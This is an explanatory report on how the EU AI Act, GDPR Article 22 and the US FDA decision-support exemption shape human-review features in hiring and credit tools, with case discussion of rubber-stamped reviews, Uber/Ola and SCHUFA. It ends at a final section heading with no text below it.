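# Legal human-oversight requirements and the review features they produce in AI products

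## What do human-oversight rules ask for, and how can they reach a product's design?

Human oversight of an AI system means involving a person who can understand, question, change or stop what the system does while it is in use. Several laws require or reward this when software helps to make decisions about people, such as which applicant gets an interview or which patient needs treatment. The main ones are the EU AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the US rule on which clinical software counts as a medical device. Companies that sell such software respond by adding review features, which let a person (the reviewer) check the product's output. Examples include a display of reasons, an approval step, an override control and a log.

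The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a simple hiring case in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a March 2026 report on recruitment. A recruiting manager opens a dashboard that shows a tool's overall score for each applicant: red, amber or green. The manager can also read each applicant's answers to the tool's questions. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green applicants, may look at some amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

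The employer would probably call this tool decision support, meaning software that informs a human decision without making it. That description fits a green applicant whose answers the manager reads and weighs against the score. Such an applicant gets substantive review, in which the reviewer considers the case and can and does change wrong outputs. The red applicants get formal review, or rubber-stamping, in which a person signs off but the output determines the result. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person without meaningful human involvement, even though a person clicked "reject" each time. Involvement is meaningful when someone with the authority, competence and information to change a decision considers it before it takes effect. The same manager can therefore make both kinds of decision on the same screen, and no vendor can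 tell from the product alone which kind a given applicant will get.

The manager may skip the red files because of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the system did not flag. There may also be too many applications to read. Training in the tool's weaknesses may help a manager who trusts the colours too much, but it does nothing for one who has no time.

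The ICO's wider report, *Recruitment rewired*, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers. Most of them regarded their tools as decision support, but the ICO concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions. The finding shows that employers' descriptions of their tools can differ from how they use them. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the employers had volunteered and the ICO did not audit them.

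### Three legal techniques

Lawmakers have written the human into these rules in different ways, and a vendor has different reasons to act under each.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) must design and build a high-risk AI system so that people can oversee it effectively. High-risk systems are those in categories the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring or regulated products. The provider therefore has an incentive to produce controls, instructions and documentation that it can show. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist for hiring tools, with two questions that a provider could answer before any recruiter uses the tool. The first is at which stages human oversight takes place, after each critical step or only at the end. The second is whether the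 design already contains mandatory human steps before the product goes on sale.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies stricter rules to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects if they are solely automated. Involving a person can therefore take a decision outside those rules. In hiring, this incentive falls first on the employer, who buys the product and decides about applicants. It reaches vendors indirectly, through customers who want a place for someone to click and a brochure that says "decision support". How much good this does depends on how much human involvement it takes to avoid the stricter rules. If any human presence counts, an employer will supply the cheapest available. If only meaningful involvement counts, the employer must either pay for real reading time or accept the stricter rules, and the ICO says explicitly that this is the employer's choice.

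In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate certain clinical software as a medical device if, among other things, it is meant to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption saves developers the time and money needed to get a product through the FDA before sale, so they have a large and direct incentive to meet this condition. The condition also favours explanation over mere approval steps. A legal commentary in the National Law Review advises developers who want the exemption to invest above all in labelling and in interfaces that support independent judgment. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law already governs people in automated decisions, gives the example of Sepsis Watch, an alert system from Duke University. Its developers worked closely with regulatory officials to make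 sure that it qualified as decision support and not as a diagnostic device. The study also points to a weakness in the statute, which depends on what the developer intends the clinician to do. A product does not lose its exemption merely because a clinician never looks at the reasons.

Suppose the recruiter's dashboard came under each technique in turn (the FDA rule does not actually cover hiring). A design duty would give the vendor a reason to add an override button and a guide to the score's known errors. A scope threshold would naturally lead the vendor to require a click on every rejection, and perhaps to log each click as proof. An exemption on the FDA model would encourage the vendor to show the answers behind each colour and supply a manual telling managers not to rely mainly on the colour. All three products would involve a human, but only some of these features would help that person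 notice a good applicant in the red pile.

When involving a person exempts a company from a burdensome obligation, the company also has a reason to claim that a person is involved without changing the product. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word to mean describing a system as having a "human in the loop" to make it look good, without saying what the human does. They attribute part of this practice to rules that exempt systems in which a human has a role. They go too far in suggesting that people lose all GDPR protection once a human takes part. Crootof and colleagues explain that such decisions fall outside Article 22 but remain subject to the rest of the GDPR.

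Liability also gives developers a reason to leave the final decision to a physician, whether or not the physician can use that authority effectively. Crootof and colleagues think that when a physician follows an algorithm's wrong diagnosis, the physician is more likely than the developer to be held liable, although the law is unsettled. IDx-DR, one of the few systems that diagnose without a clinician, is covered by malpractice insurance because no physician is there to bear the liability.

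The ICO observes that employers adopt scoring tools to reduce human labour. Substantive review puts some of that labour back, so a buyer may want a feature that satisfies the rule while taking as little of the reviewer's time as possible.

### From the rule to the person affected

An oversight rule helps a rejected applicant only if it gives a vendor or buyer an incentive, the incentive leads to a feature, the feature changes what the reviewer does, and that change leads to a better outcome for the applicant. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. For example, a survey of products with approval buttons shows that vendors responded to something, but not whether any reviewer ever declined to approve.

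A human-oversight rule can fail to reach a product's design if it applies to the wrong step of a decision. Crootof and colleagues cite Reuben Binns and Michael Veale's argument that Article 22 applies to the final decision and so can miss earlier automated steps that shape it. One such step is a ranking that determines which applications a manager opens.

Human oversight can fail between the seller and the user of a system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the AI Act obliges providers to build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, but does not oblige deployers to implement the specified measures. This argument omits a duty that narrows the gap. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence, as *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes. A competent but busy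 manager may still skip the files marked red.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, found many common assumptions about reviewers too optimistic. Reviewers may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to dispute it. Some have no power to intervene. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied. Where people rely heavily on a system's suggestions, the EDPS recommends that the organisation treat the system as if it were acting on its own and organise oversight accordingly.

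Even an attentive reviewer with full authority can leave people worse off by overruling correct outputs or introducing biases of their own. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges oversight by its results, calling it effective if it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. The paper describes three levels of ambition for the human reviewer: taking over when the system fails, detecting and correcting its errors, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. This standard also shows why the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject, is hard to interpret by itself. A rate near zero can be expected both when the tool is excellent and when the reviewer has stopped reading its outputs.

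### Taking part in a decision and supervising a system

The phrase "human in the loop" covers two different jobs, which Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish by what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision is made, the person takes part in the decision and works as a gate. If the decision goes ahead but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person supervises the system and works as a switch. For example, software that waits for a person's approval before it acts has a gate, while software that gives a person thirty seconds to object before it acts has a switch. The two can look almost identical on a screen, but only software with a switch acts when the person doesn't respond.

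A gate can fail even though it seems like the stronger safeguard because nothing gets past without a human act. In the red pile example, the manager has to click to approve each rejection and approves them all. Baum and Laux add that a person who has to act for the process to run becomes a working part of it, and can lose the distance needed to judge it. The manager is there to fill a vacancy, and questioning the tool slows that down.

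When a supervisor is inattentive, the machine's decisions stand. The supervisor must stay alert to a process that mostly runs without help, with less practice and less engagement than someone who does the work. Supervision can also come too late. In *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), the ICO warns applicants that a score below a set threshold may lead to rejection before a recruiter can review it. If someone at the company audits those rejections at the end of the month, the company can lower the threshold for later applicants, but the audit does nothing for the ones already turned away. If the company held its rejection letters until after the audit, the same audit could help those applicants too. EU platform law has a similar problem. It requires qualified staff when a user complains about a content decision, but Sebastian Schwemer and Ida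 Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), doubt that review at that stage can undo the harm of a wrongful automated removal.

A supervisor can see patterns that a gatekeeper working file by file usually cannot. Nobody can tell from a single application that the tool gives red scores mostly to older applicants, or that no applicant with a red score has reached an interview since spring. Gaube and colleagues therefore want oversight in layers, with some people correcting individual outputs and others watching the totals. Baum and Laux favour the same arrangement where one person has to be both gate and switch, because an independent supervisor further up can provide the distance that the person at the screen lacks.

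The AI Act requires effective oversight, which Baum and Laux read as requiring a capable supervisor. They conclude that this may protect people better than the GDPR, whose wording a perfunctory human check could satisfy. They have a point about the wording, but the two laws differ less in enforcement, because regulators do not accept a token human under the GDPR either, and UK law now expressly requires the involvement to be meaningful.

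### The rules in time

Of the three techniques, the GDPR threshold and the US exemption are already in operation. As of December 2026, the AI Act's design duty for high-risk systems does not yet bind anyone, so any vendors that have built features with it in mind did so before they had to.

- 27 April 2016: the EU adopts the GDPR.
- 13 December 2016: the 21st Century Cures Act becomes law in the US and takes some decision-support software out of the definition of a medical device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recounts.
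- 1 August 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force, with its duties due to apply in stages.
- January 2026: the FDA issues its current guidance on the exemption.
- 27 July 2026: an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, enters into force and postpones the high-risk duties. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls this its most consequential change.
- 2 December 2027: under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the high-risk duties begin to apply to the uses the AI Act itself lists, hiring among them. AI in regulated products follows eight months later.

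## What does the EU AI Act require a high-risk system to let people do?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to build a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, refuse or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 13 requires instructions for the deployer, Article 12 requires automatic logs, and Article 26 requires the deployer to supply competent reviewers. These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 at the earliest, so a vendor that advertises an "Article 14" feature today is only preparing for them.

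### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1) of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The article does not define "effectively", but under Article 14(2) oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the official text as of 27 July 2026.

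That aim extends to misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee, which may matter for rubber-stamping. If a vendor's instructions tell recruiters to read every application, but its usage data show that they skip the low-scoring ones, the vendor would struggle to call this unforeseeable. Whether careless review counts as "misuse" at all is an open question.

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The provider can build a measure into the product where technically feasible, identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In a hiring system, for example, the vendor can build a hold on rejection letters, but only the employer can have a second recruiter read a sample of rejected applications. The wording leaves it unclear whether a provider may pass a measure to the deployer when it could have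 built the measure itself.

Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the provider must give overseers "as appropriate and proportionate". These include understanding what the system can and cannot do, and monitoring it well enough to notice anomalies. For monitoring, overseers need totals across many cases as well as a list of known weaknesses.

Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Act does not require a provider to show that reviewers resist the system's suggestions, so a warning on the screen and a page of training material might be enough, even if neither changes what reviewers do.

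The duty to let people interpret the output correctly requires more than showing them the output. A recruiter who sees a score of 62, for example, needs to know whether it predicts performance in the job or only measures how closely a CV resembles the advertisement.

Article 14(4)(d) lets the overseer decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Act does not define these last three verbs. Plausibly, to disregard a score is to decide without it, to override it is to replace it with another result, and to reverse it is to undo something that has already taken effect. A product could let a recruiter disregard or override a score but not recall a rejection email.

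Under Article 14(4)(e), overseers must be able to intervene or to halt the system in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar. A safe state is harder to define for software that sorts people than for a machine with moving parts. For example, a hiring tool that stops halfway through a batch harms the unscored applicants if it leaves them at the bottom of the list.

None of the five abilities requires anyone to review an output before it takes effect. In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 14(4) requires a "switch" but not a "gate". A hiring tool that rejects people automatically could comply with it if a capable person monitored the tool and could intervene, although the GDPR might still prohibit such automatic rejections.

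Article 14(5) does require human confirmation before action for one kind of system, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although these are among the uses where a false match can do the most harm.

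### Instructions, and the people who follow them

According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to understand its outputs and use them appropriately, and it must come with clear and comprehensive instructions. The instructions must describe the oversight measures, including any technical aids for interpreting outputs.

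Article 13 does not clearly require a reason for every output. The AAI Institute's engineering guide, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, identifies the clauses for which explanation techniques are useful. Two of them, Article 13(3)(b)(iv) and (vii), cover information that helps explain or interpret the output, but only "where applicable". A vendor could argue that a good general account of how its scores work satisfies them. A recruiter who wants to know why a particular applicant scored 31 would need more, and the stronger legal basis for asking is Article 14's duty to enable correct interpretation.

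The deployer's duties are in Article 26. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". They must monitor the system, tell the provider and the authorities if it seems to present a risk, and suspend its use in that case. They must also inform people when they use an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them, so a job applicant should learn that a tool is involved. (Annex III is the Act's list of high-risk uses.)

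Article 26 is better read as letting deployers choose who carries out the oversight measures a provider specifies, and when, but not letting them drop the measures. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take steps to use the system according to its instructions, which must describe those measures. Article 26(3) preserves deployers' freedom to organise their own resources when they implement them. *Regulating AI Agents* claims instead that deployers need not implement the measures.

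Article 26 does not specify how much time reviewers must get. The "necessary support" it requires might include enough colleagues to share 600 applications, but the text is unclear on this.

Employers may also find it hard to show that they have met Article 26(2). The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. The association would look for a named reviewer, the decisions that person may take, the event that triggers intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Most of this is still paperwork, and an employer could produce all of it for a reviewer who has never overruled anything.

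The 2026 amendments weakened a related duty on training. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers of all AI systems to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The European Union decided that this burdened smaller companies too heavily, so providers and deployers now only have to take measures to help their staff develop that understanding. For high-risk systems, Article 26(2)'s requirements for competence and training are therefore stricter than Article 4.

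### What the logs leave out

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs are meant to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and to help the provider monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor it in operation. For most high-risk systems, the article does not list what a log entry must contain.

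Remote biometric identification is again the exception. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The Act requires logs to identify the reviewer only for these systems. The general logging duty does not expressly require a log to show who reviewed a CV score, whether that person opened the CV, how long they spent on it or whether they changed the result. Even the biometric logs need only identify the verifiers, so they might not show whether one of them had doubts.

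*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors are not enough to conform to Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, because they miss many serious failures that come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. It proposes a logging scheme that would also record transfers of authority, the system's declared and actual roles, oversight checkpoints, and who owned the final decision. It illustrates the scheme with an invented hiring process.

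This reading of the law goes further than the words of Article 12, and a provider could reply that the special rule for biometric systems would be pointless if the general duty already covered reviewers. But the purposes of the logs support it. An employer can hardly notice that its tool misjudges nurses trained abroad if the log does not show that recruiters keep overruling the tool's assessments of those nurses. Recording what reviewers do is easier to justify as engineering advice, and the AAI Institute's *Record keeping* guide already recommends logging users' changes and actions.

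So far, though, the draft European standard on logging focuses more on how the system functions than on what its reviewers do. The draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), comes from CEN, one of the bodies that write European technical standards. It explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, so that a provider or authority can check that it matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. Its examples of events include changes in sensor readings, prediction accuracy and security status. The contents list has a heading for people involved in review only under remote biometric identification. A separate clause on events that help the deployer monitor the system could still cover overrides. If it does not, a vendor could follow the standard and produce a log that does not distinguish a recruiter who read 200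 CVs from one who approved 200 scores in a minute.

This also limits what anyone can learn from an override rate. Calculating one requires both the system's output and the reviewer's decision, and the decision may be stored in another company's software.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer to each keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Where a system could cause irreversible harm, CEN's draft would extend this period until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. The longer period would help a rejected applicant who learns a year later that others like them were also turned away.

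### A CV-screening tool, clause by clause

The table uses the example of a tool that reads each CV, compares it with the job description, scores the applicant from 0 to 100 and proposes the top 30 of 600 applicants for interview. For each clause, the table lists a feature or task that would plausibly satisfy it. The Act prescribes none of these designs, and a vendor could choose others.

| Clause | What the tool or employer would need | What meeting it depends on |
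|---|---|---|
| 13: instructions | A manual covering the tool's purpose, known errors, oversight measures and the meaning of its scores | Vendor, on paper |
| 14(4)(a): limits and anomalies | A list of the jobs, languages and CV formats the vendor tested; an alert when the spread of scores shifts | Vendor for the list and alert; employer's staffing for someone to act on the alert |
| 14(4)(b): automation bias | A notice beside the ranking that low scores include known errors; a training module | Vendor, largely on paper |
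| 14(4)(c): interpretation | A display of the CV passages that raised or lowered the score | Vendor, in the product |
| 14(4)(d): refusal and reversal | A control to advance any applicant whatever the score; a delay before rejection emails go out | Vendor for the controls; employer's staffing for time and authority to use them |
| 14(4)(e): stopping | A pause control that holds all undecided applications and sends no rejections | Vendor for the control; employer's staffing for someone entitled to press it |
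| 12: logs | An automatic entry with the time, tool version, CV, job description and score | Vendor, in the product |
| 19 and 26(6): storage | At least six months' retention | Whoever controls the logs |
| 26(2): reviewers | Recruiters with competence, training, authority and support | Employer's staffing |
| 26(5): monitoring | Regular checks of results; a route for reporting problems and suspending use | Employer's staffing |
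| 26(11): notice | A message telling applicants about the tool | Employer, on paper |

Suppose the tool fails to recognise a foreign nursing qualification and gives a well-qualified applicant a score of 31, which puts her in 480th place. The vendor has supplied everything it had to, and it all works. The vendor's manual includes a warning that the tool is less reliable on foreign qualifications. If the recruiter opens her file, the display will show that the tool found no relevant degree, and the recruiter can move her to the interview list with one click.

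She still loses her chance if the recruiter stops at number 60. Article 14 does not require the recruiter to go further, and the log will record an ordinary score of 31. The log will show that nobody opened her file only if the vendor chose to record when files are opened. The vendor can probably show that it complied with Articles 12, 13 and 14, and the employer can show that it assigned a trained recruiter with authority to overrule the tool. To find fault, an authority would have to argue that the oversight was not "effective", that one recruiter with 600 files lacked the "necessary support", or that somebody should have been monitoring the totals.

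The same product would protect her much better at an employer that gave three recruiters a week to read the files. The vendor doesn't control this difference but could narrow it, for instance by estimating in its instructions how long a proper review takes. Article 13 doesn't plainly require such an estimate.

### Adding a human does not take a tool out of the high-risk class

A vendor cannot avoid these duties by leaving the final decision to a recruiter, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The Commission writes that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Classification depends on whether the system's intended purpose falls within a use listed in Annex III. The AI Act differs in this respect from both the GDPR threshold and the US exemption.

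Calling the tool "decision support" would not help either. The European Commission points out in the general part of the draft that the intended purpose depends on a provider's sales materials as well as its instructions and technical documents. A line in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses is not enough if the marketing promotes them.

There is a real exemption, in Article 6(3), for systems that fall within Annex III but do not pose a significant risk of harm. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system can qualify through any of four kinds of task. The hiring examples for three of them come from a list published by the European Commission, and the remaining one is adapted from the draft's general examples:

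- **A narrow procedural task**, such as scheduling interviews or confirming an applicant's bar membership against an official register.
- **Improving the result of completed human work**, such as flagging contradictions in a recruiter's finished assessment.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them**, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. An audit of past hiring decisions on anonymised data qualifies.
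- **A task preparatory to an assessment**, such as organising the information in CVs into a database that recruiters can search. (The Commission calls this example a narrow procedural task but cites the clause on preparatory ones, presumably by mistake.)

The CV-screening tool does not qualify for an exemption from high-risk status. The European Commission does not accept scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task, because it involves a value judgment. Nor does it accept a recommendation about a specific case as preparatory, even if a person decides afterwards. The strongest reason is in the Act itself, which always treats a system listed in Annex III as high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate things like a person's performance at work. Scoring applicants on their CVs is profiling, even if a recruiter also reads the CVs carefully.

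One of the European Commission's published examples is almost the same product. It ranks candidates for recruiters, who can review, override or supplement the results, and it is high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. In another example, on background checks, human review is formally part of the process, but the Commission considered what happens in practice, where the tool's output heavily influences who advances.

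Human involvement may still help a provider show that a system's task is narrow or preparatory, or only improves finished work. For systems that detect patterns in past decisions, the Commission says "proper human review" should be meaningful and comprehensive, and the reviewer should weigh the system's result together with the factors behind the original assessment. The system should flag and explain the discrepancies it finds. This description of review is fairly demanding, but it interprets a condition for leaving the high-risk class. Article 14 contains no equivalent for systems that remain in the class.

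In the draft, the Commission treats a tool as profiling recruiters if it looks for departures from past recruitment decisions and evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. Such a tool loses the exemption, while an audit tool that uses anonymised data keeps it. Companies that sell software for spotting recruiters who approve everything may therefore face the same high-risk duties as companies that sell the tools those recruiters use.

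Small differences can also determine whether a tool is exempt or high-risk. A CV database that recruiters search is exempt, but a sourcing tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, finds matching profiles and generates a shortlist is high-risk. The classification may depend largely on whether the order of the search results amounts to a ranking. A vendor cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting one product into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess them together if their joint output materially influences a decision. It would also assess AI agents together if they work as a group towards a high-risk purpose.

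Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

This interpretation is provisional. Article 6(5) gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue its guidelines, and the draft appeared more than three months late. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have done so by early December. Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

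The draft also covers only which systems count as high-risk. The European Commission has promised further guidelines on the requirements for those systems, which should cover Article 14, but it does not appear to have published these either. Vendors therefore have a fairly detailed official view of which systems need oversight, but almost no official guidance on what adequate oversight would look like.

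### A postponed duty and unfinished standards

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In its recitals, the European Union says compliance is more burdensome than expected because technical standards were late and the national bodies that will supervise and assess systems were slow to be set up.

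The standards turn phrases like "effectively overseen" into something an engineer can test. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Until then, a provider has to work out for itself what will satisfy an authority.

*prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, an entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), shows that the draft prEN 18229-1 originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight. The draft now covers only logging. According to CEN, it went out to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, and publication is forecast for 30 May 2027. If that forecast holds, vendors of hiring tools will have about six months between publication and the date the duty applies. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging, is further along and had reached its final draft stage by June 2026, according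 to Smith (2026) in *Two standards, one architecture*.

Germany's standards institute, DIN, published a separate draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October. The contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is more specific than Article 14 on several points. It has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and others for how quickly a person must react, for overload, and for measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. One clause covers awareness of automation bias and another covers testing for it. If the final standard requires providers to test how reviewers behave, a vendor that wants the presumption of conformity will need more than a warning beside the ranking. The headings do not show how demanding the tests would be.

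Some tools may stay exempt from Article 14 for much longer. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. The European Commission's May draft still gives that cut-off as 2 August 2026, the old starting date, but the draft predates the final amendments, and the cut-off may have moved with the other dates. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private employer could keep using an older CV-screening tool that has none of the features in the table, as long as the vendor doesn't significantly change its design.

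## When does the GDPR treat a decision as automated despite a human's involvement?

The GDPR treats a decision as automated if the person involved has no real influence on the result. It can also treat a score itself as an automated decision if the company that buys the score relies heavily on it, even if an employee there signs the refusal letter. These rules have applied since May 2018, so they already cover hiring tools that will not have to meet the AI Act's oversight duties for another year.

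### Three conditions and three exceptions

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has such effects.

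The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the CJEU reads the word broadly enough to include a calculated score. Article 22 covers only decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect. Cancelling a contract or refusing a welfare benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's own examples of covered decisions are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Choosing which fashion advert to show someone usually has too small an effect.

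Although Article 22 is phrased as a right, the CJEU reads it as a prohibition in principle, so a rejected applicant doesn't need to have objected to automation beforehand. A company can make a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

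The legal effect of human review therefore depends on whether it comes before or after the decision. If a person really considers the case beforehand, the decision falls outside Article 22. If a person reconsiders it afterwards at the applicant's request, the original decision still counts as automated, and the review is a safeguard that Article 22 requires. In a product, an approval step provides for the first kind of review and an appeals inbox provides for the second.

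### Why a nominal reviewer is tempting

In joint guidelines known as WP251, European data protection authorities say that a company cannot avoid Article 22, which covers "solely" automated decisions, by fabricating human involvement. For example, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A decision is not solely automated if a person considers other factors besides the system's recommendation before deciding.

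Under the guidelines, companies should also record how far humans are involved, and at what stage, in their assessment of the risks to people's data.

In the earlier example, an employer has 600 applicants and a tool that proposes 30 for interview. If a recruiter needs ten minutes to read an application properly, reviewing all 600 takes 100 hours. The employer could instead accept that the tool's 570 rejections are automated. It would then need one of the three exceptions, would have to tell applicants about the tool's logic, and would need someone to handle appeals. If 20 people appealed and each appeal took half an hour, that would be 10 hours' work, plus the time needed to prepare the explanations.

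A quicker option is to have the recruiter click "reject" 570 times, which takes less than half an hour at three seconds a click. Legally, this is the worst of the three options. The rejections are still automated, and an employer that believes a human made them has probably not checked for an exception, explained the logic or set up appeals.

The temptation to rush a review depends on how likely anyone is to find out. An applicant can't tell from a rejection letter whether the recruiter spent ten minutes or three seconds on the application.

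### Uber and Ola: a review team was not enough

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. It argued that a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed because Uber had not shown that the reviewers really influenced the outcome, and it described their involvement as not much more than symbolic.

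In the Ola case, the court required the company to explain how it used drivers' fraud probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about their work and pay. The scores and profiles affected drivers well before anyone considered dismissal. A driver who is offered fewer good rides because of their profile may lose income without receiving anything they would recognize as a decision.

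A company that uses fraud-detection software to flag drivers should expect to have to prove what its reviewers contributed. Naming the team and describing its procedure may not be enough. Useful evidence would include what the reviewer looked at, whether the driver had a chance to answer, and cases in which reviewers cleared a driver the software had flagged. Vendors could log this evidence, and their customers now have a reason to ask for such a log, even though the AI Act's logging duties do not clearly require one.

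Drivers also need a way to find out that they have something to challenge. Turki (2026) notes in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that Uber drivers used GDPR access requests to defend their rights. Without the right to ask a company what data it holds and how it uses them, few workers could show that a reviewer's role was only nominal.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

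SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

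The CJEU held that Article 22 can apply to SCHUFA, because producing a credit score is already a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and the German court that referred the case had found that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The score therefore played a determining role in whether the bank granted the loan.

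The court's other main reason was that a narrower reading would leave OQ without an explanation. SCHUFA would not owe her one, because it would not officially have made a decision. The bank might owe her one but could not give it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The vendor of a score therefore cannot defend itself by pointing to a human at the customer who nearly always follows the score. The vendor then needs its own exception. The German court doubted that Germany's law on scoring provided one, because that law regulates the use of scores and not their creation.

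The ruling also makes the vendor's legal position depend on other companies' behaviour. According to a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023), the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks use it. The same score could be a decision at a bank that applies it as a cut-off, but not at one that gives it a small weight among many factors. A vendor that wants to stay outside Article 22 therefore has to know how its customers use the score. It could forbid them by contract to rely on the score alone, but that would do little unless someone checked whether they complied.

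The judgment doesn't set a percentage for "strongly", and a percentage might mislead. Suppose one loan officer reads every file and refuses 97% of applicants with poor scores because their files also show poor repayment records. A second officer refuses the same share without reading any files. The test seems to depend on the score's influence, which is much greater in the second case, but a court that saw only the refusal rates could not tell the two officers apart. To show the difference, the first officer's bank would need written reasons that do not simply repeat the score.

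The bank's own refusal is assessed separately, and it is not solely automated if the bank's loan officer gives the case real consideration. Evidence of that consideration would also help SCHUFA argue that the bank does not draw strongly on its score. SCHUFA, as the vendor, and the bank, as the user, therefore both benefit from real review, although only the bank pays for the officer's time.

### KSV1870: rejected within a minute

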